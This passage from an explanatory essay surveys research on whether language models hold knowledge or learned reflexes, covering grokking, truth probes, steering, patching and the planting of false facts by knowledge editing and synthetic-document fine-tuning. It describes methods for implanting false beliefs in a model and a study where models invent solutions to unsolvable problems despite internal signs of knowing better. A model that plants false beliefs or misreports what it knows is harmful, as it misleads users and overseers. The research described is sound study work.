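For 9 + 5 on the twelve-hour clock, the answer 2 scores cos 360° = 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, which is only slightly lower. A second circle, with 150° per hour, widens the gap. The answer 2 scores 1 again, for a total of 2, while 1 and 3 score −0.87 on the new circle, for a total of 0. The best wrong answers are now 4 and 12, with a total of 1. Nanda's network used about five circles for its 113 hours.

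The change was less sudden than it looked. The researchers removed the trigonometric part from the network's output at different points in training to measure its contribution, which had been growing throughout the period when nothing seemed to happen. The memorised answers were still there and interfered with the results on new sums. Memorising thousands of answers takes larger weights than the general method does, so weight decay kept pushing the network towards the method even after it got every training example right, and eventually removed the memorised answers. Beckmann and Queloz cite related work in which a network's complexity rose while it memorised and fell as it began to generalise.

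So gradient descent built a table and then replaced it with a procedure, in the same network and with the same data. The conditions were unusually favourable, since the network had one small task with a perfect mathematical structure and saw the same examples thousands of times. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that other researchers found networks doing the same sums by a different method. The procedure is a general way of adding on a clock, but the network can't use it for anything else, so by the standard of integration the network is further from represented knowledge than a schoolchild who sometimes gets the sum wrong.

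Something similar can happen with material closer to language. According to *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* in Communications of the ACM, Charles Jin trained a language model on short programs that steer a simulated robot. Early in training, the model produced random instructions. About halfway through, its programs had correct syntax but didn't do what they should. By about three quarters of the way through, more than 90 percent of them worked.

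### When a stored fact can answer a new question

Facts such as a person's birthplace can't be calculated from a formula, so a network has to memorise them. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li studied what makes memorised facts more or less usable. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, which gave each person's date and place of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as where they had studied, and asked the same questions about the other half.

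When each person had a single biography, with the facts always in the same order, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only about 10 percent of the new questions correctly. When each person had five biographies that gave those same facts in different words and sentence orders, it answered about 97 percent correctly.

The single biography teaches the model to predict the university from all the words that come before it, including the name, the birthday and the home town. A question that contains only the name and the word "university" is a different cue, which the model hasn't been trained on. If the sentences come in varying orders, only the name always precedes the university, so the model predicts best by connecting the university directly with the name. Allen-Zhu and Li also found signs of this inside the network, where information about a person was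 already present at the name.

In another version, some people were "celebrities" with many biographies and the rest had only one each. After fine-tuning on questions about the celebrities, the model correctly answered about 87 percent of questions about the others, compared with about 4 percent when the training data included no celebrities. Training on the celebrities had apparently led the model to store facts in a way that it also used for people with only one biography.

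These results suggest that an obscure fact doesn't have to end up as a reflex. Real training text is full of celebrities in this sense, and a model may store a rarely mentioned village in as usable a form as Paris because it has learned how to store places. But this skill doesn't seem to help much when a fact is learned late and in isolation, as the sentence about zorvathine was in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment. Both studies used small models.

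### Maps with flyovers that don't exist

A network can also learn something between a shortcut and a proper map. Communications of the ACM describes a model that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi journeys in New York. It gave usable directions, but when they reconstructed the street map its answers implied, they found nonexistent flyovers and street connections. With a good map, a driver like Maha could get around a closed road, but the model often failed to handle closures and diversions and proposed impossible routes.

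How well the models recovered the underlying structure depended partly on their training examples. Vafa and colleagues found that models trained on random journeys recovered the streets better than models trained on sensible ones, and that an Othello model trained on random games did better than one trained on games between champions. Good drivers and good players avoid most of the possible moves, so records of their choices contain little information about what happens after an unusual one.

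Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) went further in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, with a test called an *inductive-bias probe*. They give a trained model a small new task that would be easy for anything with the right picture of the world, then look at how it fills in the cases it hasn't seen. Despite its name, the probe doesn't read activations.

They trained a model on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions extremely well. Then they fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet. According to Newton, this force is

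F = G × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. The model's predictions didn't follow this law. When the researchers searched for a formula that did fit them, they got physical nonsense, and a different formula for each sample of solar systems. Three commercial language models did no better when they received some of the forces in their prompts and had to predict the others, although all of them must have read Newton's law many times.

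Vafa and colleagues conclude that the orbit model had learned rules of thumb for its task, which may be too harsh. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses long before anyone had a law of gravity, and nobody would say he had only reflexes. A model doesn't need to represent forces to predict positions, so its failure shows that it lacked Newton's theory, not that it had no usable information about orbits. The commercial models are a harder case, because they had the law of gravity and didn't apply it. However, the task didn't mention gravity, so they first had to recognise what the numbers represented.

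The same test was more informative for Othello, where models tended to treat two different boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both. This is what we would expect if a network mainly learns the distinctions that help it predict the next token.

### Explaining a rule and breaking it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) found a gap between stating and applying concepts in much more familiar material. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time, but did worse when they had to recognize, produce or edit examples. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that it didn't rhyme.

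Among concepts that a model had defined correctly, the "potemkin rate" was 55 percent for recognising examples and 40 percent for producing them. The recognition rate is scaled so that 100 percent corresponds to guessing, which would be right half the time. A rate of 55 percent therefore means that the models answered about 27 percent of cases wrongly and about 73 percent correctly. That is poor for a model that has just defined the concept correctly, but well above the 50 percent expected if it had no knowledge behind the definition.

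The paper questions how much a correct definition shows about understanding. When a student defines a sonnet correctly, her teacher assumes she can probably recognise one, because people who misunderstand sonnets usually get the definition wrong too. A model may fail in ways that no student would, and then this inference doesn't work. Plenty of students also recite definitions they can't use, but testers should still give a model's correct definition very little weight. Textbooks repeat definitions in nearly the same words, so a definition is the part of a concept that a model could most easily produce by reflex.

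Broersen (2025) argues in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* that gaps like this can never close. A chatbot will state the rules of chess perfectly, including ones many amateurs don't know, and then make an illegal move. Broersen concludes that what chatbots say they know is never the basis of what they do. He thinks more training would only hide the disconnect.

Broersen's main argument is a thought experiment about a model trained on books that all give the rules of chess wrongly but report real games, in which the players follow the correct rules. The model would play correctly but explain the rules wrongly, and no part of it would detect the conflict. Broersen argues that no mechanism therefore connects a model's play to its explanations. In existing models the two are correlated only because the people who wrote the training text both understood the rules and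 followed them.

He is right that agreement in ordinary cases is weak evidence. A model that writes grammatical English and can also explain English grammar may have learned each separately, just as most people speak their language without consulting any rules. But the thought experiment, like Block's tape, shows only what *could* exist, and the hundred copies of BERT are a reason not to judge actual models by their training method. Training on the imagined books also favors keeping the rules and the games apart, because using the stated rules would make the model's predictions of the games worse, whereas using them in ordinary text would often improve its predictions.

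The Pangolin experiment is also direct evidence against "never". A statement about a chatbot sometimes led models to answer in German, although they had seen no examples of its replies, which fits a weak connection better than a missing one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a more everyday case, in which current coding agents often write down a plan and then follow it. Broersen says that behaviour rests on knowledge if different knowledge would have led to different behaviour. An agent that would have written a different program if the plan had been different meets that condition, even if, as Broersen might answer, it is only continuing a text that contains a plan.

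The same condition suggests a fairer test than waiting for an illegal move. An experimenter could invent a version of chess in which knights move three squares and then one, instead of two and then one, and explain the rule in the prompt. The model would have no records of such games to imitate. If it states the new rule correctly but keeps moving its knights the old way, that would be the disconnect Broersen describes. If its knights start to move differently while its bishops still move normally, the stated rule has guided its play, even if it sometimes makes mistakes.

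## Looking inside the model

If a language model playing chess starts moving its knights by a newly invented rule, the rule must have influenced the moves, but the moves alone don't show how. Researchers can record every activation of an open model while it reads a sentence, and they can change any of those activations and let the network continue. But each layer produces thousands of unlabeled activations for every token.

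### Training a probe

Probes, which Arghal and colleagues used to recover a model's map of its grid, are one way to find out what activations contain. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for image-recognition networks, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), and Azaria and Mitchell applied the idea in 2023 to the truth of sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, which works like this:

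1. The researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country".
2. They give each statement to the language model and record one layer's activations at the last word. The model processes text from left to right, so the activations at earlier words can't reflect the whole statement.
3. The probe turns these activations into a number between 0 and 1, without access to the statement itself.
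4. Training adjusts the probe's weights so that the number moves towards 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. The language model doesn't change.
5. The researchers test the probe on new statements, preferably about a subject that was not in its training examples.

Azaria and Mitchell's probe was a small neural network. Many later probes are *linear*, which means that they only multiply each activation *h* by a weight *w*, add everything up and squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1:

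output = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)))

A layer's activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear probe's weights define a *direction* in this space, and the probe's output depends on how far along that direction the point lies, which is why researchers speak of a "truth direction". They often score it by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher output than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses this score to check whether a direction found in one task also works in another.

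A high score may be due to the probe and not the language model, because a powerful enough probe could compute the answer itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this by giving each word a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that learned the random labels well was good at memorising, so its success with real labels was weaker evidence about the language model. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) keeps its probes as simple as possible for the same reason.

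Another control is to ask what the probe would find if a rival explanation were true. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) does this with sequences from a process that moves between hidden states and outputs a symbol at each step. A model could track the probability of each hidden state, or only the probability of each possible next symbol. The researchers measured how much better the probe performed than it could have from next-symbol probabilities alone. For one process, Mess3, the two sets of probabilities are linearly equivalent, so a linear probe can't tell them apart, and the probe showed no advantage, as expected.

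Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The significance of a probe's success also depends on where the information could have come from. A probe that detects "France" after a prompt containing the word "France" has found little more than the prompt. But the words "Tripoli is a city in Libya" aren't enough to tell whether the sentence is true, so a probe that really detected truth would have found something that the model's weights supplied.

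A probe's failure is hard to interpret too. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that linear probes of a single layer can miss information that is stored elsewhere or in a more complicated form. The researcher may also have chosen the wrong labels. Early linear probes of Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of Othello moves, did badly at classifying discs as black or white. Neel Nanda and colleagues later labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe then worked well. This makes sense because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it.

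### Statements with "not" in them

Levinstein and Herrmann applied Azaria and Mitchell's method to a version of Meta's LLaMA with 33 billion weights. They always tested a probe on a subject it had not trained on, and accuracy ranged from 69 to 97 percent. They then negated some of the statements, producing sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes' accuracy on the science facts fell from roughly 82 percent to between 37 and 41 percent on the negated versions, which is worse than chance.

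A probe that ignored the word "not" would be wrong about a negation whenever it was right about the original, so it would have scored about 18 percent. Negation therefore did affect the probes' output, though not in the way it affects truth. Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training examples raised accuracy on the negated science facts to between 53 and 60 percent. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the original examples.

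Later work offers a more hopeful explanation. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a finding by Bürger and colleagues that models mark truth along two directions. One is a general truth direction, *g*. The other, *p*, depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. In a simplified version of this picture, the activations contain:

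- *g* + *p* for a true affirmative sentence
- −*g* − *p* for a false affirmative sentence
- *g* − *p* for a true negated sentence
- −*g* + *p* for a false negated sentence

A linear probe that trains only on affirmative sentences has no way to separate *g* from *p*, so it learns their sum. Suppose the two directions are at right angles. A true negated sentence then gets the score

(*g* + *p*) · (*g* − *p*) = |*g*|² − |*p*|²

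If both parts are equally strong, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If *p* is stronger, the score is negative and the probe labels true sentences false. That could explain a result below 50 percent even though the model has a general marker of truth. It may also explain why the extra training helped so little. The 550 negated statements were only about 3 percent of more than 16,000 training examples, so a probe could still do very well by relying on the sum.

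In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) addressed the criticism that truth probes fail to generalise. According to Friedman and Duede, Marks and Tegmark concluded that sufficiently large models have a clear linear structure for truth, which carries over between sets of statements. The negation failure therefore applies to particular probes on models from 2022 and 2023, and does not prove that language models lack a marker for truth.

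It is less clear that one direction works for everything. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* looked for a direction that separates correct from incorrect lines of reasoning, which are much harder to judge than sentences about cities. Accuracy exceeded 69 percent in several parts of the network. The study suggests that each kind of reasoning needs its own direction. This lack of uniformity is a weakness, though the model might still use all of these directions in the same way.

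### Changing the state

To find out whether a model uses some information, a researcher can change it and watch the output. *Steering* adds a direction to the activations:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

*Patching* replaces some of the activations with those the model produced for another text. With either method, the researcher should say beforehand what will happen if the activations carry the supposed content.

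Researchers can run Evans's hundred-sentence test on a model, with the injury under their control. Suppose a researcher thinks that a set of activations represents the country in a prompt about France. She replaces them with the corresponding activations from a prompt about Japan. The model should now give Tokyo as the capital, the yen as the currency and Japanese as the language, while its answer to 7 × 8 should stay the same. If only the capital changes, she has found something tied to one response. She also needs to test random changes of the same size, because any large enough change will alter the output.

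If a prompt says, for example, that Anna believes the cup is blue but that it is really red, a capable model can answer questions about both her belief and the real colour. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found that the network uses a shared "slot" to hold a colour, rather than one place for Anna's colours and another for real ones. A separate mechanism, the "router", selects whose colour the question is about.

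The evidence comes from experiments that exchanged parts of the activations. Steele and colleagues identified the slot with questions about belief and then used it to change answers about reality, and vice versa. The answers moved 87 to 95 percent of the way to the other colour in three models (Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B), against about 3 percent for the comparison. Exchanging the router had little effect, at most 16 percent. The state used for one kind of question therefore also worked for the other, as we would expect if the models used a reusable piece of information rather than two separately learned answers. The three models are small by current standards, and colours of cups are an easy case.

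*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) combines probes with interventions to apply Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for belief to whole layers and to single *attention heads*. Each attention layer contains many heads, which process different information in parallel.

| Standard | How Mendozza and Søgaard tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probes for truth | Large models distinguish true from false statements well |
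| Use | Steering along the probe's direction | Behaviour changes reliably |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, also applied to other sets of statements | Moderate in all models |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on varied subjects | The same truth direction works across subjects |

The results were most encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state play the right causal role.

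The result for use matters most because the truth probes of 2023 lacked it. But Herrmann and Levinstein asked for the change in behaviour one would expect of a belief, not just a reliable one. A direction that only made the model more likely to print the word "true" would also change behaviour reliably. Better evidence would be a change in what the model concludes from the sentence, such as whether it still recommends Tripoli to someone who wants to visit Libya. Moderate coherence is also a limitation, because coherence covers cases such as negation.

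### Readable but not used

Several studies have looked for information that a probe can read but that doesn't affect the output. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examines when in training this gap appears. Xun tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, on four kinds of simple task, using eight copies of each model saved at different points in training. After 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, a linear probe could already read the right answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. The largest model's own output was then close to guessing, at about 0.52, and reached 0.91 only at the end of training.

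Xun also steered each model along the direction that the probe had found. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, this had no more effect than a random push. It made the right answer less likely in four early cases and more likely in only one. About two of 48 results would pass Xun's threshold by chance, so the single success may mean nothing. Xun concludes that a probe can read information accurately from a direction even when steering along that direction is useless.

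This doesn't show that the models represented the answers without using them. The 12-billion-weight model improved from 0.52 to 0.91, so it must have used the information in some form. It may have used directions other than the one a probe could read most easily. The intervention was also very weak. At most, it changed the gap between the scores of the right token and its highest-scoring alternative by 0.016, which changes the odds between them by less than 2 percent. For the two largest models, the effect was smaller than the measurement noise. The probe's near-perfect accuracy so early in training also suggests that it may have found something simple that the network had copied from the prompt. Repeating the experiment on two OLMo-2 models gave similar but weaker results.

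Some information takes longer to become readable. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), also on Pythia models, used probes to look for an association set up in the prompt, with six possible values. The probe's accuracy rose steadily throughout training in the 1.4-billion-weight model but never got reliably above chance in the two smallest models.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, studied information that a model can only have got from its prompt. They placed ordinary, unrelated words on a grid, such as one with four rows and four columns, and gave the model a long walk from each word to a neighbouring one. The model never received the grid itself. To check whether its activations came to reflect the grid, they calculated

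sum over neighbours of (distance between activations)² / sum over all pairs of (distance between activations)²

This ratio falls as the activations of neighbouring words become more similar. It fell as the walks got longer, so the models (OLMo-2-13B and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3) had picked up the layout.

Lepori and colleagues call a representation *deployable* in a situation if it helps cause the model's response there, and *inert* if a probe could read it but the model doesn't use it. They gave models a walk through a grid of words. The models continued the walk correctly when it was part of their own unfinished reply. When it was in the user's message, they often failed to name a possible next word, although their activations reflected the grid just as well. They also did badly when the prompt gave examples pairing each word with the one two steps below it and they had to complete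 a new pair. They got about 40 percent right on the four-by-four grid and did worse on most other versions. Some models got over 75 percent of the same problems right when the prompt listed each word's row and column.

The models could learn the rule, and they had information about the grid, but they didn't combine the two. This may be because the activations for the words reflected the grid less well when the words appeared again in the examples than they had during the walk. The information was apparently usable only where the model had formed it, much as the sentence about Plato and Aristotle was usable only in the form learned in training. Models that write out their reasoning, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had limited success, and those two now have stronger successors.

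### Knowing and saying

A model may also hold the right information but put something else in its answer. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) gave seven models 313 solvable mathematical problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions with missing or contradictory information. The models often made up solutions to the unsolvable ones. The researchers trained one probe to predict whether a problem was actually solvable, which they call knowledge, and another to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable in its answer, which they call verbalization.

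The knowledge probes reached AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.87 and the verbalization probes from 0.83 to 0.94. The cosine between the two probes' directions ranged from 0.26 to 0.65, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. When the researchers hinted that a problem might be unsolvable, the verbalization probe's classification changed far more often than the knowledge probe's. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, with the strongest general hint, the verbalization probe's classification alone changed in 55 percent of cases and the knowledge probe's alone in 8 percent.

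This would fit a model that represents a problem as unsolvable but answers it by learned reflex. The evidence is weaker than the names of the probes suggest. Whether a problem is solvable doesn't depend on the hint, and the researchers trained the knowledge probe on answers to all the prompts together, so its training favoured a direction that hints didn't affect. The verbalization probe had to predict the model's output, which the hints did change. A cosine of 0.26 also doesn't prove that the two directions are separate. Two random directions in that model's 4,096-dimensional activation space would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so these directions have something in common.

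Steering is better evidence, and Xiros and colleagues used it to make models decline unsolvable problems more often. Earlier studies they describe had mixed results. Sanyal and colleagues found that steering a model along a direction for solvability left its final answers unchanged. Lavi and colleagues were able to control whether a model declined by choosing directions for their effect on declining rather than for a probe's accuracy. This supports the suspicion about Xun's experiment that the best direction for reading need not be the one the model uses.

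Further training can change how a model reads out information without changing the information much. *Represented but misread* (2026) tests models on a task about the authorship of texts, before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Probes on the words of a text did about equally well in both versions. When the researchers patched activations from one version into the other, the difference in answers came mainly from the tokens after the text, where the model processes the question and computes its answer. In OLMo 2, patching the words of the text had no effect. A change in a model's answers after training is therefore poor evidence that it has learned or forgotten something.

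Even right answers can have shaky support. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, asked 16 models about 4,411 facts and mathematical problems in many forms, with different wordings, formats, surroundings and languages. They measured how far the activations just before the answer moved from their position for the original question, after subtracting the shift that affected all questions alike:

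stability = 1 / (1 + average drift)

A drift of 1 is the typical distance between two different facts of the same kind, so it gives a stability of 0.5.

They then looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in the original form. For questions with more stable activations, Qwen2.5-7B also answered 83.8 percent of the reworded forms correctly, compared with 66.3 percent for questions with less stable activations. To avoid circularity, they measured stability in each comparison without the kind of rewording used to test the answers. Some facts may be more familiar to the model, which would make both its activations and its answers more stable.

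The average stability of factual items in the same model was only 0.41, which corresponds to a drift of about one and a half times the distance between different facts. Yet the model answered correctly 81 percent of the time, so most of the drift must be in activations that don't decide the answer. Larger models weren't consistently more stable. A stability score can help identify answers likely to fail when somebody rephrases the question, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer is a reflex.

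### Signs of the kind of processing

Some researchers have looked for a sign of how the model is working, whatever the subject. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked GPT-4o to rate how much reasoning each of a large set of exam questions needed, from 0 to 1. They then subtracted the average activations for recall questions from the average for reasoning questions:

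direction = mean(activations, reasoning questions) − mean(activations, recall questions)

The resulting direction separated the two kinds of question in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights, across subjects and in more than one language. Questions that GPT-4o rated higher also tended to lie further along the direction, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B. Programming problems, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the boundary. Adding the direction to the activations improved the models' performance on reasoning problems.

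The result is narrower than the title of Hong and colleagues' paper suggests. They classified the questions, not how the models answered them, and measured the activations before the answer began. A famous puzzle could therefore fall at the reasoning end even if the model had memorised its solution. One could test whether the direction detects memorised answers by training a model on the solutions to half of a set of problems and checking whether those problems move towards the recall end. The steering result shows that the direction affects how a model works, but it might do so by making the model write out more steps.

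Recall and reflex are different, as the example of the teacher who immediately says "Paris" shows. A model could also go through a long chain of reasoning steps by rote. The direction may well measure how much working out a question requires, but each step could still come from either reflex or knowledge.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, come much closer to the distinction. They start from a neuroscience theory that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that a person becomes aware of information when it enters a shared "workspace" that these processes can read from. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), contrasts a plan for a shopping trip, which people can describe and reason about, with the brain's adjustments to their posture, which they can't.

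To look for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, the researchers developed the *Jacobian lens*. For a given layer, it estimates how a small change in the activations would affect the network's last layer, both at the current token and at later ones. The researchers average this effect over a thousand texts to get a table of numbers, J:

J = average of (change in last layer / change in this layer)

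Multiplying a layer's activations by J and converting the result into token scores in the usual way gives a list of words that the activations tend to make the model output at some point, though not necessarily next. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and "introspect deeply", it only counted, while these lists included words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts".

Gurnee and colleagues found that the representations behind these words form a workspace that the model uses for more than preparing speech. The model could hold a concept in this workspace when told to, and use it in several tasks. Most of what the network represented lay outside the workspace. When the researchers suppressed the workspace, the model still wrote fluently, parsed its input and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it didn't write down.

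Researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles whenever somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without an interruption, and removing the related representations largely undid the improvement. Something the model had learned to say was guiding what it did, which is evidence against Broersen's claim that what chatbots say they know is never the basis of what they do. The finding also resembles Stich's contrast between beliefs and stored rules of grammar.

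The workspace is better understood as showing which information is available for flexible use at the moment than as separating knowledge from reflex. Knowledge the model isn't currently processing, including nearly all of its geography, is outside the workspace but is still knowledge, just as a sleeping teacher still knows that Paris is the capital of France. A reflex could also put a word into the workspace. If the name "warfarin" always brought up "danger", the lens would show "danger" whether or not the patient had stopped taking the drug. And automatic inferences may still respond to evidence, as the arm's fast corrections respond to the position of the target.

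Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens captures the workspace only approximately and that, unless researchers extend it, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), two neuroscientists discuss the research from the perspective of the brain theory. Their commentary isn't fully independent, because they were in touch with Anthropic during the work and their questions influenced the research.

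### Why the inside needs the outside

All these methods depend on labels that come from people. A marker of popularity can be mistaken for a marker of truth, and Friedman and Duede point out that a label such as "widely believed by experts" would likewise fit nearly all the same sentences as "true". They argue that researchers can't tell which state they have found without studying what the model does in many different circumstances. Krakauer and colleagues similarly argued in 2017 that neuroscience needs careful studies of behaviour.

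Friedman and Duede's best example is the difference between believing something and *accepting* it. A barrister may treat her client's innocence as settled throughout a trial while privately doubting it. Her acceptance guides what she says, fits with her other claims and covers every aspect of the case, so it could meet the standards of use, coherence and uniformity. If the client happens to be innocent, it is also accurate. But unlike a belief, which should respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings, her acceptance depends on what is at stake and ends with the trial.

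A probe trained on a list of statements in one setting can't detect the difference between learned reflex and represented knowledge. Friedman and Duede seem too pessimistic, though, in doubting that probes are suited to the task. In the experiment about Anna's cup, Steele and colleagues showed that activations can reveal how a network separates what somebody believes from what is true. The experiment worked because the belief and the truth gave different answers to their questions. Behaviour alone can't show whether a shared state produces the answers, since Block's tape machine would answer such questions correctly without one.

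Researchers can collect both kinds of evidence in the same conversation. Suppose a user starts a game in which Lyon is the capital of France. A truth probe may then classify "Lyon is the capital of France" as true. The user interrupts the game to ask where to send a real letter to the French government. If the model answers Paris and the probe's classification changes back, the internal state was tracking what is true in the game. If the model answers Paris but the probe still classifies the Lyon sentence as true, the answer doesn't depend on what the probe was measuring.

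## Planted facts: does a model believe what it was trained to say?

We learn more from probes and behavioural tests when we know how a model learned an answer. Nobody outside the developer knows which sentences about Paris a commercial model was trained on, so researchers can instead plant a fact, usually a false one. They choose the claim, write the text that teaches it and keep an untouched copy of the model for comparison. Suppose the trained copy then gives 450°F (232°C) as the oven temperature professional bakers use for a cake, while the original copy gives the usual 350°F (177°C). The difference must come from the planting, but researchers still have to find out whether the model believes the new answer or only repeats it.

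### Three ways to plant a fact

The simplest way is to state the claim in the prompt, which leaves the weights as they were.

*Knowledge editing* changes the weights directly. Many editing methods treat part of a layer as a store in which a key retrieves a value. The key *k* is the pattern of activations for a subject such as "the capital of France", and the value *v* is a pattern that leads to the answer. If W is the layer's table of weights, the method looks for a change Δ such that

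(W + Δ)*k* = *v*

while other keys go on retrieving what they did before. With the right *v*, the model now answers "Rome". But nothing in the equation refers to the ministries, the president's address or the trains from Lyon, so it would take some luck for all of these to change as well. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested for such "ripple effects" in 2023 and found that the leading editing methods didn't change related facts consistently. Budding saw the same weakness in the edits that moved the Eiffel Tower.

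In *synthetic-document fine-tuning*, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the claim for granted. The researchers then train the target model on these documents as if they were ordinary pretraining text.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared the three methods on 24 facts, planting one at a time in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. For the prompts, they had Claude write 20 versions and kept the most convincing. For the edits, they split the description into single-sentence claims and inserted them with a recent method called AlphaEdit. For the fine-tuning, they used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

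They sorted the facts by how hard each would be to believe. The "cutoff" is the date when the model's original training text ends.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution |
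| After the cutoff | 5 | In December 2024, the Assad government crushed an uprising in Syria |

The cake fact is one of the egregious ones. In its invented world, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

Slocum and colleagues measured what they call *belief depth*, which has three parts: whether the model uses the fact in other tasks, whether it maintains the fact under scrutiny and argument, and whether its activations represent the fact as they do true statements.

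### From the oven to the repair budget

To test how widely the model used the cake fact, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The last task takes several steps of reasoning, because the model has to infer that a hotter oven wears out sooner and so costs more to maintain. Another language model judged whether each reply fitted the planted fact or the true one, and skipped unclear replies.

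Prompted and fine-tuned models used most of the planted facts in such tasks, though less reliably when the facts were egregious and the task was practical. Edited models mostly didn't use them. One planted claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, for reasons that show up in brain scans. When a user asked whether finance students should take neuroscience courses, the fine-tuned model recommended them and cited the made-up research, while the edited model listed general points for and against. Adding more edits didn't reliably help, but AlphaEdit was designed for short claims with one subject and one object, so a story with many parts is a hard test for it.

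The variety of the documents mattered a lot. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the description, it did about as well on direct questions as a model trained on varied documents, but much worse on indirect ones. O'Neill and colleagues found the same with zorvathine, and Allen-Zhu and Li with their invented biographies.

The researchers also checked for what they called a "trigger reflex", in which a direct question or a keyword sets off the planted answer. When they surrounded their questions with up to ten unrelated and provocative clauses, the fine-tuned models gave the planted answers as often as before. The models also gave these answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. The answers therefore didn't depend on a narrow cue, and the oven and budget tasks show that the planted information could affect more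 than one kind of output.

Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report less success with this in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, which describes work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, mostly with OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Their models often recalled a planted fact when asked about it but ignored it in a later task where it mattered. Writing documents closer to the task sometimes helped. For example, a general statement that European regulators prefer defensive programming might not affect how a model reworks TypeScript code, whereas documents about regulators and TypeScript might. The most effective remedy was to put the test's own prompts at the start of the training documents, although this damaged some models. Both remedies work by tying the fact more closely to a cue, so passing the test after such training is weaker evidence of represented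 knowledge.

Fine-tuning can also cause the opposite problem, making the model bring up the planted fact where it is irrelevant. For example, a model trained on the claim that an advisory committee had voted unanimously for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, could mention the drug to a user who had asked about careers in health policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by mixing in the web pages and by starting each synthetic document with a fixed marker, so that the model learned to bring up the subject mainly after the marker. Højmark and Scheurer left out the marker, and in some experiments the web pages, because they wanted the fact to come up. How often a fact appears unasked therefore depends partly on how the training data was prepared, and is a poor measure of how well the model has integrated it.

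### Under pressure

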